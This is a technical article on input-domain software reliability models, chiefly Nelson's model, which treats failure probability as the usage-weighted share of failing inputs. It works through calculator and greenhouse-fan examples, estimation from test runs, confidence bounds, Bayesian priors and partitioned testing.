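# Input-domain reliability models: software failure probability as the usage weight of failing inputs

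## Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, a report for the US Navy, defined software reliability as the probability that a program runs "without failure for a specified time in a specified environment". Input-domain models derive a failure probability from the inputs that a program can receive. Some inputs make the program fail and the rest do not, and the failure probability is the share of use that falls on the failing inputs. Customers can hold a supplier to such a figure in a contract, and test managers can use it to decide when to stop testing. The definition does not depend on how the program works inside, so it also applies to a neural network that sorts images or a language model that answers questions.

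A pump fails because its parts corrode and crack, and two pumps of the same make fail at different times, but a program does not wear out and every copy of it behaves alike. A failure probability for software can therefore seem odd. *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, by Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi, describes the resulting view that a program is either correct or incorrect, so its reliability is either one or zero. That view is consistent, but it does not distinguish a program that fails once in ten million uses from one that fails every day.

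### Fault, failure-causing input and failure

Take the squaring key of a pocket calculator that accepts whole numbers from 0 to 999. Its program has three lines:

```
function square(n)
    r : 16-bit unsigned integer := n * n
    return r
```

A 16-bit unsigned integer can hold values up to 65,535. The square of 255 is 65,025, which fits, but the square of 256 is 65,536, which does not. When a result is too large, the machine keeps only the remainder after division by 65,536, so the key returns 0 for 256, and for 300 it returns 24,464 instead of 90,000.

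The fault is the "16-bit" in the second line. It is a defect in the program text, and it has been there since the programmer typed it, whether or not anyone ever presses the key. A failure is an event: somebody enters 300 and the display shows 24,464. The failure-causing inputs are the numbers from 256 to 999, and these 744 numbers together make up the failure set. The input domain, the set of all inputs that the program can receive in one run, has 1,000 members. A run is one execution on one input. (Safety engineers call it a demand.)

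A fault does not cause a failure every time the machine executes it. Here the machine executes the faulty line on every run, yet the answer is still right on 256 of the 1,000 inputs. According to Malaiya's *Software Reliability*, a failure occurs only if the faulty code runs and its effect reaches the output. In a large program, most inputs may never lead to the faulty line. An input that causes a failure may also look ordinary. According to Musa and Ackerman's *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989), it may differ from an input that works by a single bit out of thousands. The older literature uses these terms inconsistently. Farr writes "error" for what is here called a failure, and Lyu's *Software Reliability Theory* (2002) notes that engineers also use "error" for the human mistake that put the fault into the program.

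Testers use the word "oracle" for whatever determines that an output such as 24,464 is wrong. For the squaring key the oracle is arithmetic; for other programs it may be a written specification, an older program that people trust, or a person who labels each output. The choice of oracle changes the failure count. If the calculator's manual guarantees correct squares only up to 65,535, the key has no failures by the manual's standard but 744 failure-causing inputs by its owner's expectations. Hecht (1977), in *Measurement, Estimation, and Prediction of Software Reliability*, a report for NASA, saw a use for both standards. A supplier under contract can answer only for departures from the specification, while a buyer comparing mathematics packages may count any answer he finds unacceptable, even one that the specification allows. Hecht asked only that anyone reporting a reliability figure state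 which standard it is based on. Numerical programs also need a tolerance, since a result that is off in the twelfth decimal place is usually good enough.

### Where the chance comes in

If a user enters 300 a thousand times, the key returns 24,464 every time. For any one input the probability of failure is zero or one, as in the all-or-nothing view. The randomness comes from which input arrives next. The program's designer does not know what number the next user will type, but may know fairly well what users type overall. The usage distribution gives the probability that each input occurs in use. Musa and Ackerman, like most writers on the subject, call it the operational profile.

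Suppose that the calculator's users mostly enter small numbers, in these proportions:

| Number entered | Inputs in the group | Share of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 10 | 0.60 | correct |
| 10 to 99 | 90 | 0.30 | correct |
| 100 to 255 | 156 | 0.08 | correct |
| 256 to 999 | 744 | 0.02 | wrong |

Nearly three quarters of the possible inputs fail, but users enter them in only one run in fifty, so the failure probability of one run, written θ, is 0.02. If people entered all thousand numbers equally often, θ would be 0.744 with the same program and the same fault. A failure probability therefore depends on both the program and its usage distribution, and a figure given without that distribution has no definite meaning.

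Lyu names two reasons why engineers treat software failure as random. Programmers make mistakes unpredictably, so nobody knows where the faults are, and nobody knows which input comes next. Only the uncertainty about inputs enters into θ. The squaring key has θ = 0.02 whether or not anyone has found the fault. When a tester estimates θ from a limited number of runs, not knowing about the fault makes the estimate uncertain.

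Users do not choose inputs at random, but Farr justifies treating their choices as random because there are so many possible combinations of input that ordinary use looks like random selection among them. He also argues that the passing of time does not itself cause software errors; failures appear scattered over time because varied inputs arrive over time. Software cannot wear out, but Hecht notes that the measured reliability of an installed program can get worse or better with no change to its text, because the input data, the computing environment or the load on the system has changed.

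Hecht's list also shows how broadly "input" must be defined. If the calculator had a memory key, the result of "add to memory" would depend on both the stored number and the typed one, so the input would be the pair. Musa and Ackerman count a late response as a failure when the requirements set a time limit, and in that case the input includes the load on the machine at that moment. A program is deterministic only with respect to everything its behaviour depends on. If an analyst leaves out some of these factors, the same "input" can succeed on one run and fail on another.

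Real usage distributions are coarser than the one for the calculator. Malaiya reproduces one for a telephone service that forwards calls to its subscribers. Voice calls make up 0.74 of its operations, fax calls 0.15 and the entry of new numbers 0.10. An audit of the database has probability 0.009, adding and deleting a subscriber have 0.0005 each, and recovery from a hardware failure has 0.000001. Each line covers many inputs, and the list doesn't show how use divides among them. Malaiya advises subdividing the heavily used lines, and he splits voice calls five ways according to whether the subscriber has a pager and whether anyone answers. Even a good list depends on knowledge of users that developers often lack. According to *1970s the founding decade of software reliability research* (2024), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, researchers have rarely studied either the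 people who build the systems or the people who use them.

An analyst could find θ exactly for the squaring key by trying all 1,000 inputs, but hardly any useful program allows this. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need nearly 600 years. The input domain is finite, as Hecht says, because computer words have finite length, but testers still have to sample from it.

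### From runs to hours

Engineers who combine software with hardware usually want a failure rate per hour. If a program performs r runs an hour and each run fails with probability θ, the expected number of failures in an hour is r × θ. An owner who presses the squaring key 30 times an hour will see an average of 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 failures an hour, or one every 100 minutes.

That average alone does not determine the chance of an hour without failure. If the runs are independent, the probability is 0.98^30, or 0.545. Reliability engineers usually write e^(−λt) for the probability of no failure in a time t at a constant rate λ, and with λ = 0.6 and one hour this gives 0.549. The two values are close because θ is small. With two runs an hour and θ = 0.5, the rate would be one failure an hour, and the formula would give 0.37 instead of the correct 0.25. The formula also depends on the runs being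 independent. Someone who works down a column of three-digit numbers will get a string of wrong squares in one sitting and then none for days. The long-run average may still be 0.6 an hour, but e^(−0.6) no longer gives the chance of an hour without failure.

The natural unit depends on the system. Hecht recommends failures per run for batch jobs and telephone switching, and failures per hour for systems that handle a continuous stream of data, such as the control of electric power distribution. He accepts that processing speed links the two units, but advises against pooling their statistics because batch and continuous systems mostly fail in different ways. Musa and Ackerman are more willing to convert between the units. They divide the operation of a continuous system into runs, and where they cannot measure processor time directly, they multiply the number of commands by the average time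 per command.

### Two families of reliability model

Researchers have estimated reliability in two main ways. Time-based models describe a program during debugging, as testers run it and programmers repair the faults that cause failures. The gaps between failures tend to grow, and the modeller fits a curve to them and extends it. Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model, which Gokhale and colleagues describe as the first of its kind, starts from a fixed number of faults, all equally likely to cause a failure, so every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Input-domain models describe a single version of a program. The analyst considers which inputs fail and how much of the program's use falls on them, and ignores the order and timing of past failures. According to a chapter from the National Academies, these models make no dynamic assumption about the failure process.

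The two approaches need different records. For a time-based model, the tester logs the processor time between failures and need not record the inputs that caused them. In Musa and Ackerman's example, the early gaps are 3, 30, 113 and 81 seconds, and the gaps before the 97th and 98th failures are 1,261 and 1,800 seconds. They estimate from 98 failures in 11.03 processor hours that the failure rate was about 13 an hour at the start of system test and is now about 0.85, and that unlimited testing would produce about 105 failures in all. The estimate still depends on the inputs, because Musa and Ackerman have testers choose test cases in proportion to use, and they apply a correction (a factor of two in this example) when testers skip repetitive cases to save time.

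An input-domain estimate needs a fixed version of the program, a usage distribution, a set of test inputs with a known relation to that distribution, and the oracle's verdict on every run. The tester has to count successful runs as well as failed ones. Gokhale and colleagues judge time-based models cheaper because input-domain models usually require long testing with representative inputs. They also report that time-based models tend to underestimate the number of remaining errors in programs with a complex structure.

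Lyu leaves input-based models out of his survey because, he argues, runs differ widely in length, which can make the proportion of successful runs misleading, and the result does not combine with the time-based figures for hardware. The first objection is fair for a program in which one run takes a millisecond and another takes an hour, though an analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by defining a run as a smaller unit of work, such as one transaction. The second matters much less when the number of runs per hour is known. Neither objection applies to a program such as an emergency shutdown system, which has to respond correctly on the rare occasions when a plant needs it, and whose idle time in between doesn't matter.

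### Eldred Nelson and the TRW study

The best-known input-domain model is named after Eldred C. Nelson (1917–2008), a physicist by training who worked at TRW, an American aerospace and defence contractor. According to the Nuclear Museum, J. Robert Oppenheimer recruited him at Berkeley for the Manhattan Project, and he led a group in the theoretical division at Los Alamos before moving into private industry. *Software reliability study* (Thayer, Lipow and Nelson, 1976) describes the TRW team's work, which also appeared that August as a technical report of the Rome Air Development Center, a US Air Force laboratory. A book version, *Software reliability: a study of large project reality* (Thayer, Lipow and Nelson, 1978), followed.

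By 1975, according to an estimate that Farr quotes, software cost three or four times as much as hardware in Air Force weapons systems, and the military had no way to write a reliability requirement for software as it did for equipment. Contractors such as TRW could study software reliability because they had the projects. *Software Requirements*, by Bell and Thayer, also at TRW, used problem data too and listed ballistic missile defence among its subjects. Shape of Code's *Software Reliability* (2016) calls the 1978 book the only wide-ranging public source of detailed software project data its writer knows of, and asks why it was forgotten so quickly.

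Readers who search for "Nelson" and "reliability" will mostly find Wayne Nelson, a statistician who had no part in the input-domain model. He wrote *Applied Life Data Analysis* (1982), and the Nelson–Aalen estimator, a method for data on the lifetimes of products and patients, is named partly after him.

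## Defining the figure: Nelson's input-domain model

Nelson proposed his definition in a 1973 TRW report, *A Statistical Basis for Software Reliability Assessment*, three years before his study with Thayer and Lipow. Farr later described the model and each of its assumptions, along with the changes TRW made to it in 1976.

### The program as a function

Nelson treats a program as a function on its input domain D. The domain contains N inputs, and each input is the full set of data values that one run needs. For input i there is a required output f(i) and an actual output f′(i), and the two may differ because the program has faults. If they differ by more than a tolerance Δ_i, the input is failure-causing. A variable y_i records the verdict:

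y_i = 0 if |f′(i) − f(i)| ≤ Δ_i, and y_i = 1 otherwise.

A program that crashes returns no output to compare. Salganik (2000), in *Using Time and Stochastic Models for Software Reliability Forecasting and Analysis*, covers this case by defining a run as ending in either a result or a breakdown, so a crash also gives y_i = 1.

For example, a program might set the speed of a greenhouse fan from two sensor readings, temperature x and humidity z. Each reading is at least 0 and less than 1, so every input is a point in a square with sides of length 1.

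```
function fan(x, z)
    if x < 0.51 then base := 40 else base := 42
    return base + correction[floor(20 * x)][floor(20 * z)]
```

The output is a percentage of full speed. The table `correction` holds 400 small adjustments, one for each 0.05 by 0.05 block of the square.

The program has two faults. In Fault 1, the programmer typed 0.51 instead of 0.50 for the value of x at which the requirements put the change from 40 to 42, so the fan runs two percentage points too slow when x is at least 0.50 and below 0.51. In Fault 2, the programmer typed 50 instead of 5 in the table entry for the block where both readings lie between 0.90 and 0.95, so the fan runs at 92% instead of 47% in that block.

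With a tolerance of one percentage point, both faults cause failures, and the failure set consists of a vertical strip with area 0.01 and a block with area 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. With a tolerance of three points, the strip would no longer belong to the failure set, although the program would be the same. The tolerance is therefore part of the definition of failure, and testers need to set it before they count failures.

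### Counting the failing inputs

Suppose that the sensors report three decimal places. Each reading then has 1,000 possible values, and the domain has a million inputs. The strip contains 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 of them and the block 50 × 50 = 2,500. Nelson's simplest measure is the count ratio, the number of failing inputs n_F divided by the number of all inputs:

θ = n_F / N = 12,500 / 1,000,000 = 0.0125.

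This is the probability that a run fails if every input has the same chance of selection.

In a 1977 discussion of Nelson's 1973 report, Hecht objected that nobody could measure this ratio in practice, because N is often far too large to try every input. If the greenhouse sensors deliver 64-bit floating-point numbers, each reading has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible values, and there are about 2 × 10³⁷ possible pairs of readings.

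Hecht also considered counting code segments, meaning runs of statements without a branch, instead of inputs. The measure would be the number of correct segments divided by the total number of segments. He saw that this had the same problem, because a segment that works on one set of data may fail on another. In the fan program, the segment `base := 40` gives the right speed at x = 0.30 and the wrong one at x = 0.505.

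The count ratio also depends on the number format, a weakness that would remain even if a machine could try every input. Floating-point numbers lie much closer together near 0 than near 1, and only one in 1,023 of the 64-bit values from 0 up to 1 is 0.5 or more. Over all the 64-bit values in that range, the failing share of the fan program's inputs is about 0.00002 instead of 0.0125, although the faults and the greenhouse are the same.

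### Weighting each input by its use

Nelson's fuller version gives each input i a probability p_i, the chance that use of the program selects it. The probabilities add up to 1, and the failure probability of one run is

θ = Σ p_i y_i.

The sum adds up the probabilities of the failing inputs, and the count ratio is the special case in which every p_i equals 1/N. For continuous inputs, a density p(x, z) takes the place of the separate probabilities and an integral takes the place of the sum:

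θ = ∫∫ y(x, z) p(x, z) dx dz,

taken over the whole domain. Since y is zero outside the failure set, this is the integral of the density over the failure set alone. Under uniform use the density is 1 everywhere in the square, so θ is simply the area of the failure set, 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125. The number format now makes almost no difference, because where the machine's numbers lie closer together, each one carries less probability.

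When θ is an integral, it can be 0 for an incorrect program, because correctness requires y_i = 0 for every input and θ = 0 requires only that the failing inputs have no weight. Suppose that another version of the program divided by x − 0.3 and crashed when x was exactly 0.3. The failing inputs would form a line, which has no area, so θ would be 0 under any smooth density. With three-decimal sensors, the same crash would occur in one run in a thousand.

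Because of the weighting, θ depends on both the program and how it is used, whereas the count ratio depends only on the program once the number format is fixed. A repair changes some of the y_i and a new customer changes the p_i, so either can change θ. A repair that affects only inputs nobody uses leaves θ unchanged.

Farr describes a model by Sugiura, Yamamoto and Shiino that falls between counting failing inputs and weighting them by usage. It divides the domain into a user space, from which inputs actually come, and the remainder, which testers never exercise. The failing share of the user space can differ from that of the whole domain. In Nelson's terms, the model gives equal weight to every input in the user space and no weight to the rest.

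Hecht wanted figures that would allow comparisons between programs of different sizes. In his example, a batch program called ABLE has to meet a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs, while a program called BAKER has failed 15 times in its last 1,000. ABLE may be very short and run on a small machine, and BAKER may be much longer and run on a large one. He suggested dividing the failures per run by the number of machine instructions in the program and, if necessary, by the word length. If ABLE fails once in 1,000 runs and BAKER is 20 times as long, BAKER has the better index even though it fails 15 times as often. The index may help a manager compare programming methods, but it isn't the probability that a run fails.

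Hecht's advice to report failures rather than successes is easier to accept. An unreliability figure starts from zero, can be written conveniently in powers of ten and gives meaningful ratios. Repairing Fault 1 in the fan program raises the reliability of a run from 0.9875 to 0.9975, which looks like a small gain, but it lowers θ from 0.0125 to 0.0025, so the program fails one-fifth as often.

### Where the weights come from

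Because nobody can assign 2 × 10³⁷ probabilities one at a time, Nelson suggests dividing the range of each input variable into subranges and giving each subrange a probability based on its expected use. Farr gives the example of a distance in nautical miles, split into four categories at 1,500, 2,500 and 3,500. If a quarter of all distances in use are expected to exceed 3,500, the top category gets probability ¼. Farr considers the need to establish this distribution the biggest drawback of Nelson's models.

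Assigning probabilities to subranges also leaves open how use is distributed within each one. Suppose an analyst knows only that one run in ten has x between 0.50 and 0.60. The strip that Fault 1 affects is a tenth of that subrange. If use is even within the subrange, the strip contributes 0.01 to θ, but the true contribution could be anything from 0 to 0.10, so an analyst who reports 0.01 is assuming even use.

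The 1976 TRW study regroups Nelson's sum. It divides the domain into regions that do not overlap, and Nelson proposed drawing them by logic path, so that all inputs in a region take the same route through the code. Each region then splits into inputs that succeed and inputs that fail, and θ is the total probability of the failing parts. The fan program has two paths:

| Path | Share of runs | Probability of failing part | Chance of failure on this path |
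|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.0100 | 0.0196 |
| x at least 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0025 | 0.0051 |
| All runs | 1.00 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

The regrouping lets a tester work on one region at a time without changing θ. Both paths contain failing and working inputs, so it does not separate the two kinds. Brown and Lipow, also writing in the 1970s, asked for regions in which every input is equally likely to fail. Farr thought such regions were impossible to determine.

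### Several runs in a row

If n runs draw their inputs independently from the same usage distribution, the probability that all of them succeed is

R(n) = (1 − θ)^n.

For the fan program under uniform use, R(100) = 0.9875^100, or about 0.284. The average number of runs up to and including the first failure is 1/θ = 80.

Nelson knew that real runs often follow a pattern, with one input variable rising steadily from run to run. He therefore let the probabilities depend on the position of the run in the sequence. If p_ij is the probability that run j uses input i, then run j fails with probability

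θ_j = Σ p_ij y_i (summed over i),

and the probability of n successes becomes

R(n) = (1 − θ_1)(1 − θ_2) … (1 − θ_n).

Suppose a technician checks the fan by stepping the temperature reading through 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995, while humidity varies uniformly. In run 51 the reading is 0.505, inside the strip, so θ_51 = 1. In runs 91 to 95 the temperature is in the range of the bad table entry, and each run fails with probability 0.05, the chance that humidity is also in the entry's range. All the other runs succeed. The hundred values of θ average (1 + 5 × 0.05)/100 = 0.0125, the same as under uniform use, but R(100) is 0 because run 51 is certain to fail. Two sequences with the same average failure probability can therefore have very different chances of finishing without a failure.

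Letting θ_j vary does not cover every pattern. Suppose the technician starts at a randomly chosen step and goes round until all hundred are done. Each run, considered alone, now has θ_j = 0.0125, and the product again gives 0.284. But every such sweep includes the reading 0.505, so the true chance of finishing without a failure is still 0. The product formula is exact only if θ_j stands for the probability that run j fails given that all earlier runs succeeded, which equals the plain probability when the runs are independent. The sum of the plain probabilities, θ_1 + … + θ_n, gives the expected number of failures whether or not the runs are independent, and the chance of at least one failure can never exceed it.

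### From runs to execution time

*Towards a conceptual framework of software run reliability modeling* disputes the contrast engineers often draw between input-domain models and models that use time, as well as the label "time-independent" for input-domain models. Hardware engineers measure the life of a component in hours, miles or whole numbers of operations, so on this view a count of runs is also a kind of time.

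The conversion to seconds takes one step of algebra. A product of probabilities is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, so if run j takes τ_j seconds of processor time, then

R(n) = exp(−Σ λ_j τ_j), with λ_j = −ln(1 − θ_j) / τ_j.

Farr gives the corresponding formula for hardware reliability as R(t) = exp(−∫ Z(s) ds), with the integral taken from 0 to t. Here Z is the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a component that has survived so far fails in the next short interval. Nelson's product has the same form, with a hazard rate that stays constant during each run and may jump when the next run starts. The two formulas agree at the end of each run. The constant rate within a run is a convention, since the model does not specify when during a run a failure appears.

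Because of the logarithm, the simple rate, θ divided by the run time, is accurate only for small θ. If each run takes 0.2 seconds and fails with probability 0.0125, the exact rate is 0.0629 per second and the simple rate is 0.0625. In the earlier example with θ = 0.5 and two runs an hour, the exact rate is 2 × 0.693 = 1.386 an hour, while the simple rate is 1. The exact rate gives the correct probability of an hour without failure, e^(−1.386) = 0.25.

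An hourly figure also needs to specify whether the hours are clock time or processor time. If the fan program runs once a minute and uses 0.2 seconds of processor time per run, it fails on average 0.75 times per clock hour and 225 times per processor hour. When runs differ in length, the long-run number of failures per processor hour is θ divided by the usage-weighted average run length in hours. An analyst who records run lengths can therefore calculate this rate even when they vary widely.

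### What else has to hold

The model requires that the input determine the output, so an input has to include any stored value that affects the output, such as the number in the calculator's memory. Each stored value added enlarges the domain, and the usage distribution must cover it too. If an analyst cannot list everything that affects the output, y_i can instead be the fraction of runs on input i that fail. The sum Σ p_i y_i then still gives the average failure probability, but one successful test of an input no longer shows that the next run on it will succeed.

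The oracle has to be right too, and small errors in it matter more as programs improve. Suppose the oracle catches every real failure of the fan program but also rejects 1% of the correct outputs. The apparent failure probability is 0.0125 + 0.9875 × 0.01, or about 0.0224, nearly twice the true value. For a program with a true θ of 0.00001, the same oracle would give an apparent failure probability of about 0.01, and almost every reported failure would be false.

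Each value of θ belongs to one version of the program. Tian (2023), summarizing Nelson's model in *Software Reliability and Safety*, specifies repeated sampling without fixing faults. If testers find Fault 1 after 60 runs, repair it and run 40 more, the first 60 runs come from a program with θ = 0.0125 and the last 40 from one with θ = 0.0025. The proportion of failures over all 100 runs does not estimate θ for either version. Tian therefore considers input-domain models appropriate for acceptance testing, when a customer decides whether to take a finished version, and reliability growth models appropriate for long-term trends during debugging.

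### When the size of the error counts

Nelson's y_i is either 0 or 1, so a fan that runs two points too slow counts the same as one that runs at almost double the required speed. Weiss and Weyuker (1988), in *An extended domain-based model of software reliability*, replace the single cut-off with a tolerance function that describes the acceptable level of correctness. Their reliability measure depends on this function and the usage distribution. They present it as generalising the probability that the software is correct, and show that it can provide many natural models of reliability.

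A simple way to apply the idea is to give each input a penalty between 0 and 1 in place of y_i. Suppose that the penalty is the error in fan speed divided by 50, with a maximum of 1. Inputs in the strip are off by 2 points and get a penalty of 0.04, and inputs in the block are off by 45 and get 0.9. Under uniform use the average penalty is

0.01 × 0.04 + 0.0025 × 0.9 = 0.00265.

Fault 2 causes only a fifth of the failures but contributes 85% of this score. A programmer with time to repair one fault would choose Fault 1 based on the number of failures, but Fault 2 based on the score. A grower with heat-sensitive plants would probably also choose Fault 2.

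The score, however, is an average penalty rather than the probability of an event, so it cannot go into the formula for n successful runs. The same 0.00265 could come from rare large errors or from frequent small ones. The score also depends on the scale, about which users may reasonably disagree. Hecht points out that in batch processing an aborted program and an inaccurate result have much the same consequence, since somebody has to correct the program and run it again. In a real-time control system, an abort can be far more serious than a brief wrong output.

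Hecht preferred to report failures in general classes, such as aborts, gross output errors and inaccurate output, rather than on a severity scale made for one user, because organisations could then merge their data. An analyst can use these classes with Nelson's model by computing a failure probability for each. For the fan program, this gives 0.01 for inaccurate output and 0.0025 for gross errors, and each figure can go into the formula for n runs separately.

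## Estimating the figure from test runs

A tester who does not know a program's failure set can estimate θ by sampling. The tester draws n inputs independently from the usage distribution P, runs the program on each one and has the oracle judge every output. If f of the runs fail, the estimate is

θ̂ = f / n.

Each run fails with probability θ, so the expected number of failures in n runs is nθ. The expected value of f/n is therefore θ, which makes f/n an unbiased estimate. The formula does not include the usage weights because inputs that users choose more often are also sampled more often in the test.

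The estimate f/n from a single test can still differ noticeably from θ. Its variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. For the fan program under uniform use, with θ = 0.0125, the estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard deviation of 0.0035. A test of that length produces 12.5 failures on average, and about three in four such tests would produce between 9 and 16.

For small θ, the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of θ, is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures. An error of about 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or some 100,000 runs at θ = 0.001, the figure Salganik gives.

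A customer who only has to accept or reject the program can often decide sooner with the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential analysis, which Salganik applies to Nelson's model. Suppose that a failure probability of 0.01 is good enough and 0.02 is unacceptable. The tester keeps a running score, adding 0.0102 for every success and subtracting 0.693 for every failure, so one failure cancels about 68 successes. Each change is the natural logarithm of the outcome's probability at 0.01 divided by its probability at 0.02. To limit the chance of accepting a bad program to 1 in 100 and of rejecting a good one to 1 in 10,000, the tester accepts at a score of 4.6 and rejects at −9.2. The decision takes about 1,500 runs on average if θ is 0.01 and 2,300 if it is 0.02. Salganik puts both averages at about 450, which is too low, since even a program that never failed would need 454 runs to pass.

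### Confidence bounds and clean tests

When failures are rare, a customer usually wants an upper limit on θ. The 99% upper confidence bound is the value of θ at which a test would have only a 1% chance of producing f or fewer failures. With no failures the calculation is short, because n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − θ)^n. To claim that θ is below 0.001 with 99% confidence, the tester needs

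0.999^n ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 = 4,602.9,

or 4,603 clean runs. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs is 4.6/θ for 99% confidence and 3/θ for 95%.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility company whose software had to shut down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings called for it. The design allowed one failure in 1,000 demands, a fairly modest requirement because a simpler system without software served as a backup. The utility had a simulator that could generate realistic demands, and it offered the regulator 5,000 of them without a failure. Supporting the 1-in-1,000 figure would take 6,636 demands in total with one failure and 8,403 with two.

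A clean test of this length is hard even for a program that deserves to pass:

| True θ | Chance of 4,603 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% |
| 0.0005 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 95% |

A program twice as good as required fails the test nine times in ten, so a supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs one many times better than the contract requires.

The 99% means that at least 99% of the bounds computed this way lie above the true θ. It is not the probability that this particular program has θ below 0.001. To calculate that probability, an analyst needs a prior belief about θ.

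### Starting from a prior belief

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior distribution, which describes what someone believes about θ before testing, and uses the test results to update it to a posterior distribution. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced Bayesian formulas for programs that pass every test. These formulas are useful because f/n is 0 whether a program has passed ten tests or ten million.

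The simplest choice is a uniform prior, in which every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After f failures in n runs, the posterior mean is (f + 1)/(n + 2), which becomes

1/(n + 2)

when no run has failed. The estimate is 0.5 before any test and about 0.00022 after 4,602 clean runs. At that point the posterior probability that θ is below 0.001 reaches 99%, one run earlier than with the classical bound.

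A uniform prior on the failure probability θ is a strong assumption. It puts half its weight on programs that fail in more than half their runs, and 99.9% on programs with a failure probability above 0.001. Few people would believe that of software that has already been through ordinary debugging. It also gives no weight to the program being entirely correct. An analyst with better information can use a prior proportional to (1 − θ)^(b−1), which is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and seeing b − 1 clean runs. Setting b to 10,001 adds 10,000 successes that nobody observed, so the analyst should be able to justify them. *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure*, a thesis on Miller's model, discusses how to obtain such information about a program and combine it with random testing.

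The posterior also gives the chance that the program will keep working. Under the uniform prior, after n clean runs, the next m runs all succeed with probability

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 4,602 clean runs, the predicted probability of no failure is 99% over the next 46 runs, 82% over the next 1,000 and 50% over the next 4,603. Littlewood and Wright prefer to write safety requirements in this form. They argue that people given a 99% bound on the failure probability θ are tempted to treat θ as 0.001, although the remaining 1% covers everything from 0.001 to 1. If a regulator knows only that θ has a 99% chance of being no more than 0.001, the worst-case probability of failure on the next run is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011. More testing reduces this doubt, but Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out that it will rarely be possible to collect enough evidence to remove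 it completely.

### Sampling each part of the domain separately

Testers often want to give rare but important inputs more runs than users give them. Brown and Lipow's 1975 estimator allows this. The tester divides the domain into subdomains D_j, runs n_j inputs drawn from P within each one, counts f_j failures there and computes

θ̂ = Σ P(D_j) f_j / n_j.

Suppose 90% of use falls in one subdomain and 10% in another, and the tester runs 500 inputs in each. One run fails in the first subdomain and ten fail in the second. The estimate is 0.9 × 1/500 + 0.1 × 10/500 = 0.0038. Dividing all 11 failures by all 1,000 runs gives 0.011, which would be right only for users who divided their time equally between the two subdomains. Researchers who test neural networks use the same weighted sum over many small cells.

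The variance of the estimator is Σ P(D_j)² θ_j(1 − θ_j)/n_j, where θ_j is the failure probability within subdomain j. If the true values in the example are 0.002 and 0.02, the precision of a 1,000-run test depends on how the tester divides the runs:

| Runs in the 90% subdomain | Runs in the 10% subdomain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0.00194 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.00190 |
| 742 | 258 | 0.00171 |
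| 100 | 900 | 0.00405 |

With plain sampling from P, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.00195. Dividing the runs in proportion to use never increases this, but here it hardly reduces it, because the gain depends on how much the failure probabilities differ between subdomains. The best division gives each subdomain runs in proportion to P(D_j) √(θ_j(1 − θ_j)), and plain sampling would need about 1,290 runs to match it. But to find that division, the tester needs a fair idea of the θ_j, which the test is supposed to measure. A division based on a poor guess, such as one that puts 100 runs where 90% of the use is, doubles the error.

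Partitioning can also loosen the bound on θ when no run fails. If all 1,000 runs succeed under plain sampling, the 99% bound is 0.0046. With 500 successful runs in each subdomain, it rises to 0.0083, because all the failing inputs might lie in the heavily used subdomain, which got only half the runs. Duran and Wiorkowski (1980) similarly concluded that, under reasonable conditions, making sure that tests cover every logic path gives no better assurance of correctness. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) compared plain and partitioned sampling by their chance of exposing at least one failure, and found that subdomains help when failing inputs are concentrated in some of them.

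Pasquini, de Agostino and Di Marco (1996), in *An input-domain based method to estimate software reliability*, tried to learn more from each successful run by using knowledge about kinds of fault. Their method classifies the faults a program might contain and gives each class a distribution over the inputs that could activate it. The method reduces the extent of these distributions as more tests succeed.

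If the only possible mistake in the first line of the fan program is a threshold set too high, the failing inputs form a strip that starts at x = 0.50. One success at x = 0.502 then shows that the strip is at most 0.002 wide. Similarly, one clean run in each of the 400 blocks rules out every seriously wrong table entry, whereas simply counting 400 clean runs would only put θ below about 0.011. The stronger conclusion holds only if the list of fault classes is complete, which the test cannot confirm.

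### Testing to find defects and testing to measure

Most testers try to make programs fail by choosing boundary values, heavy loads and inputs that reach every statement. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, call this debug testing and compare it with operational testing, in which testers draw inputs from P. They measure the failure probability that remains after programmers repair every failure found. They assume that the oracle is perfect and that each repair removes one whole failure region (a set of failing inputs that belong together) without adding new failures.

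Let region i have probability q_i in use and probability d_i of being hit by one debug test. After T runs, the expected remaining failure probability is

Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^T for operational testing, and
Σ q_i (1 − d_i)^T for debug testing.

With a single region, debug testing is better exactly when d is greater than q, that is, when a test chosen on the tester's hunches is more likely to hit the region than a run drawn from ordinary use. If the two kinds of test differ in cost and the probabilities are small, the comparison is between d and q, each multiplied by the number of runs the budget allows for that method.

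With several regions, finding more failures does not always mean delivering a better program. In one example, a program has θ = 0.015, made up of one region of 0.01 and five of 0.001, and the aim is to reduce θ to 0.01 or less with six runs. The debug tester makes one run in each of six subdomains, each of which contains one region. The run aimed at the large region finds it with probability 0.01, and the results depend on how well the tester guesses where the small ones are:

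| Method | Chance of finding at least one failure | Chance of reaching θ ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 0.087 | 0.058 |
| Debug testing, small regions found with certainty | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Debug testing, small regions found with probability 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.176 |
| Debug testing, small regions found with probability 0.5 | 0.969 | 0.041 |

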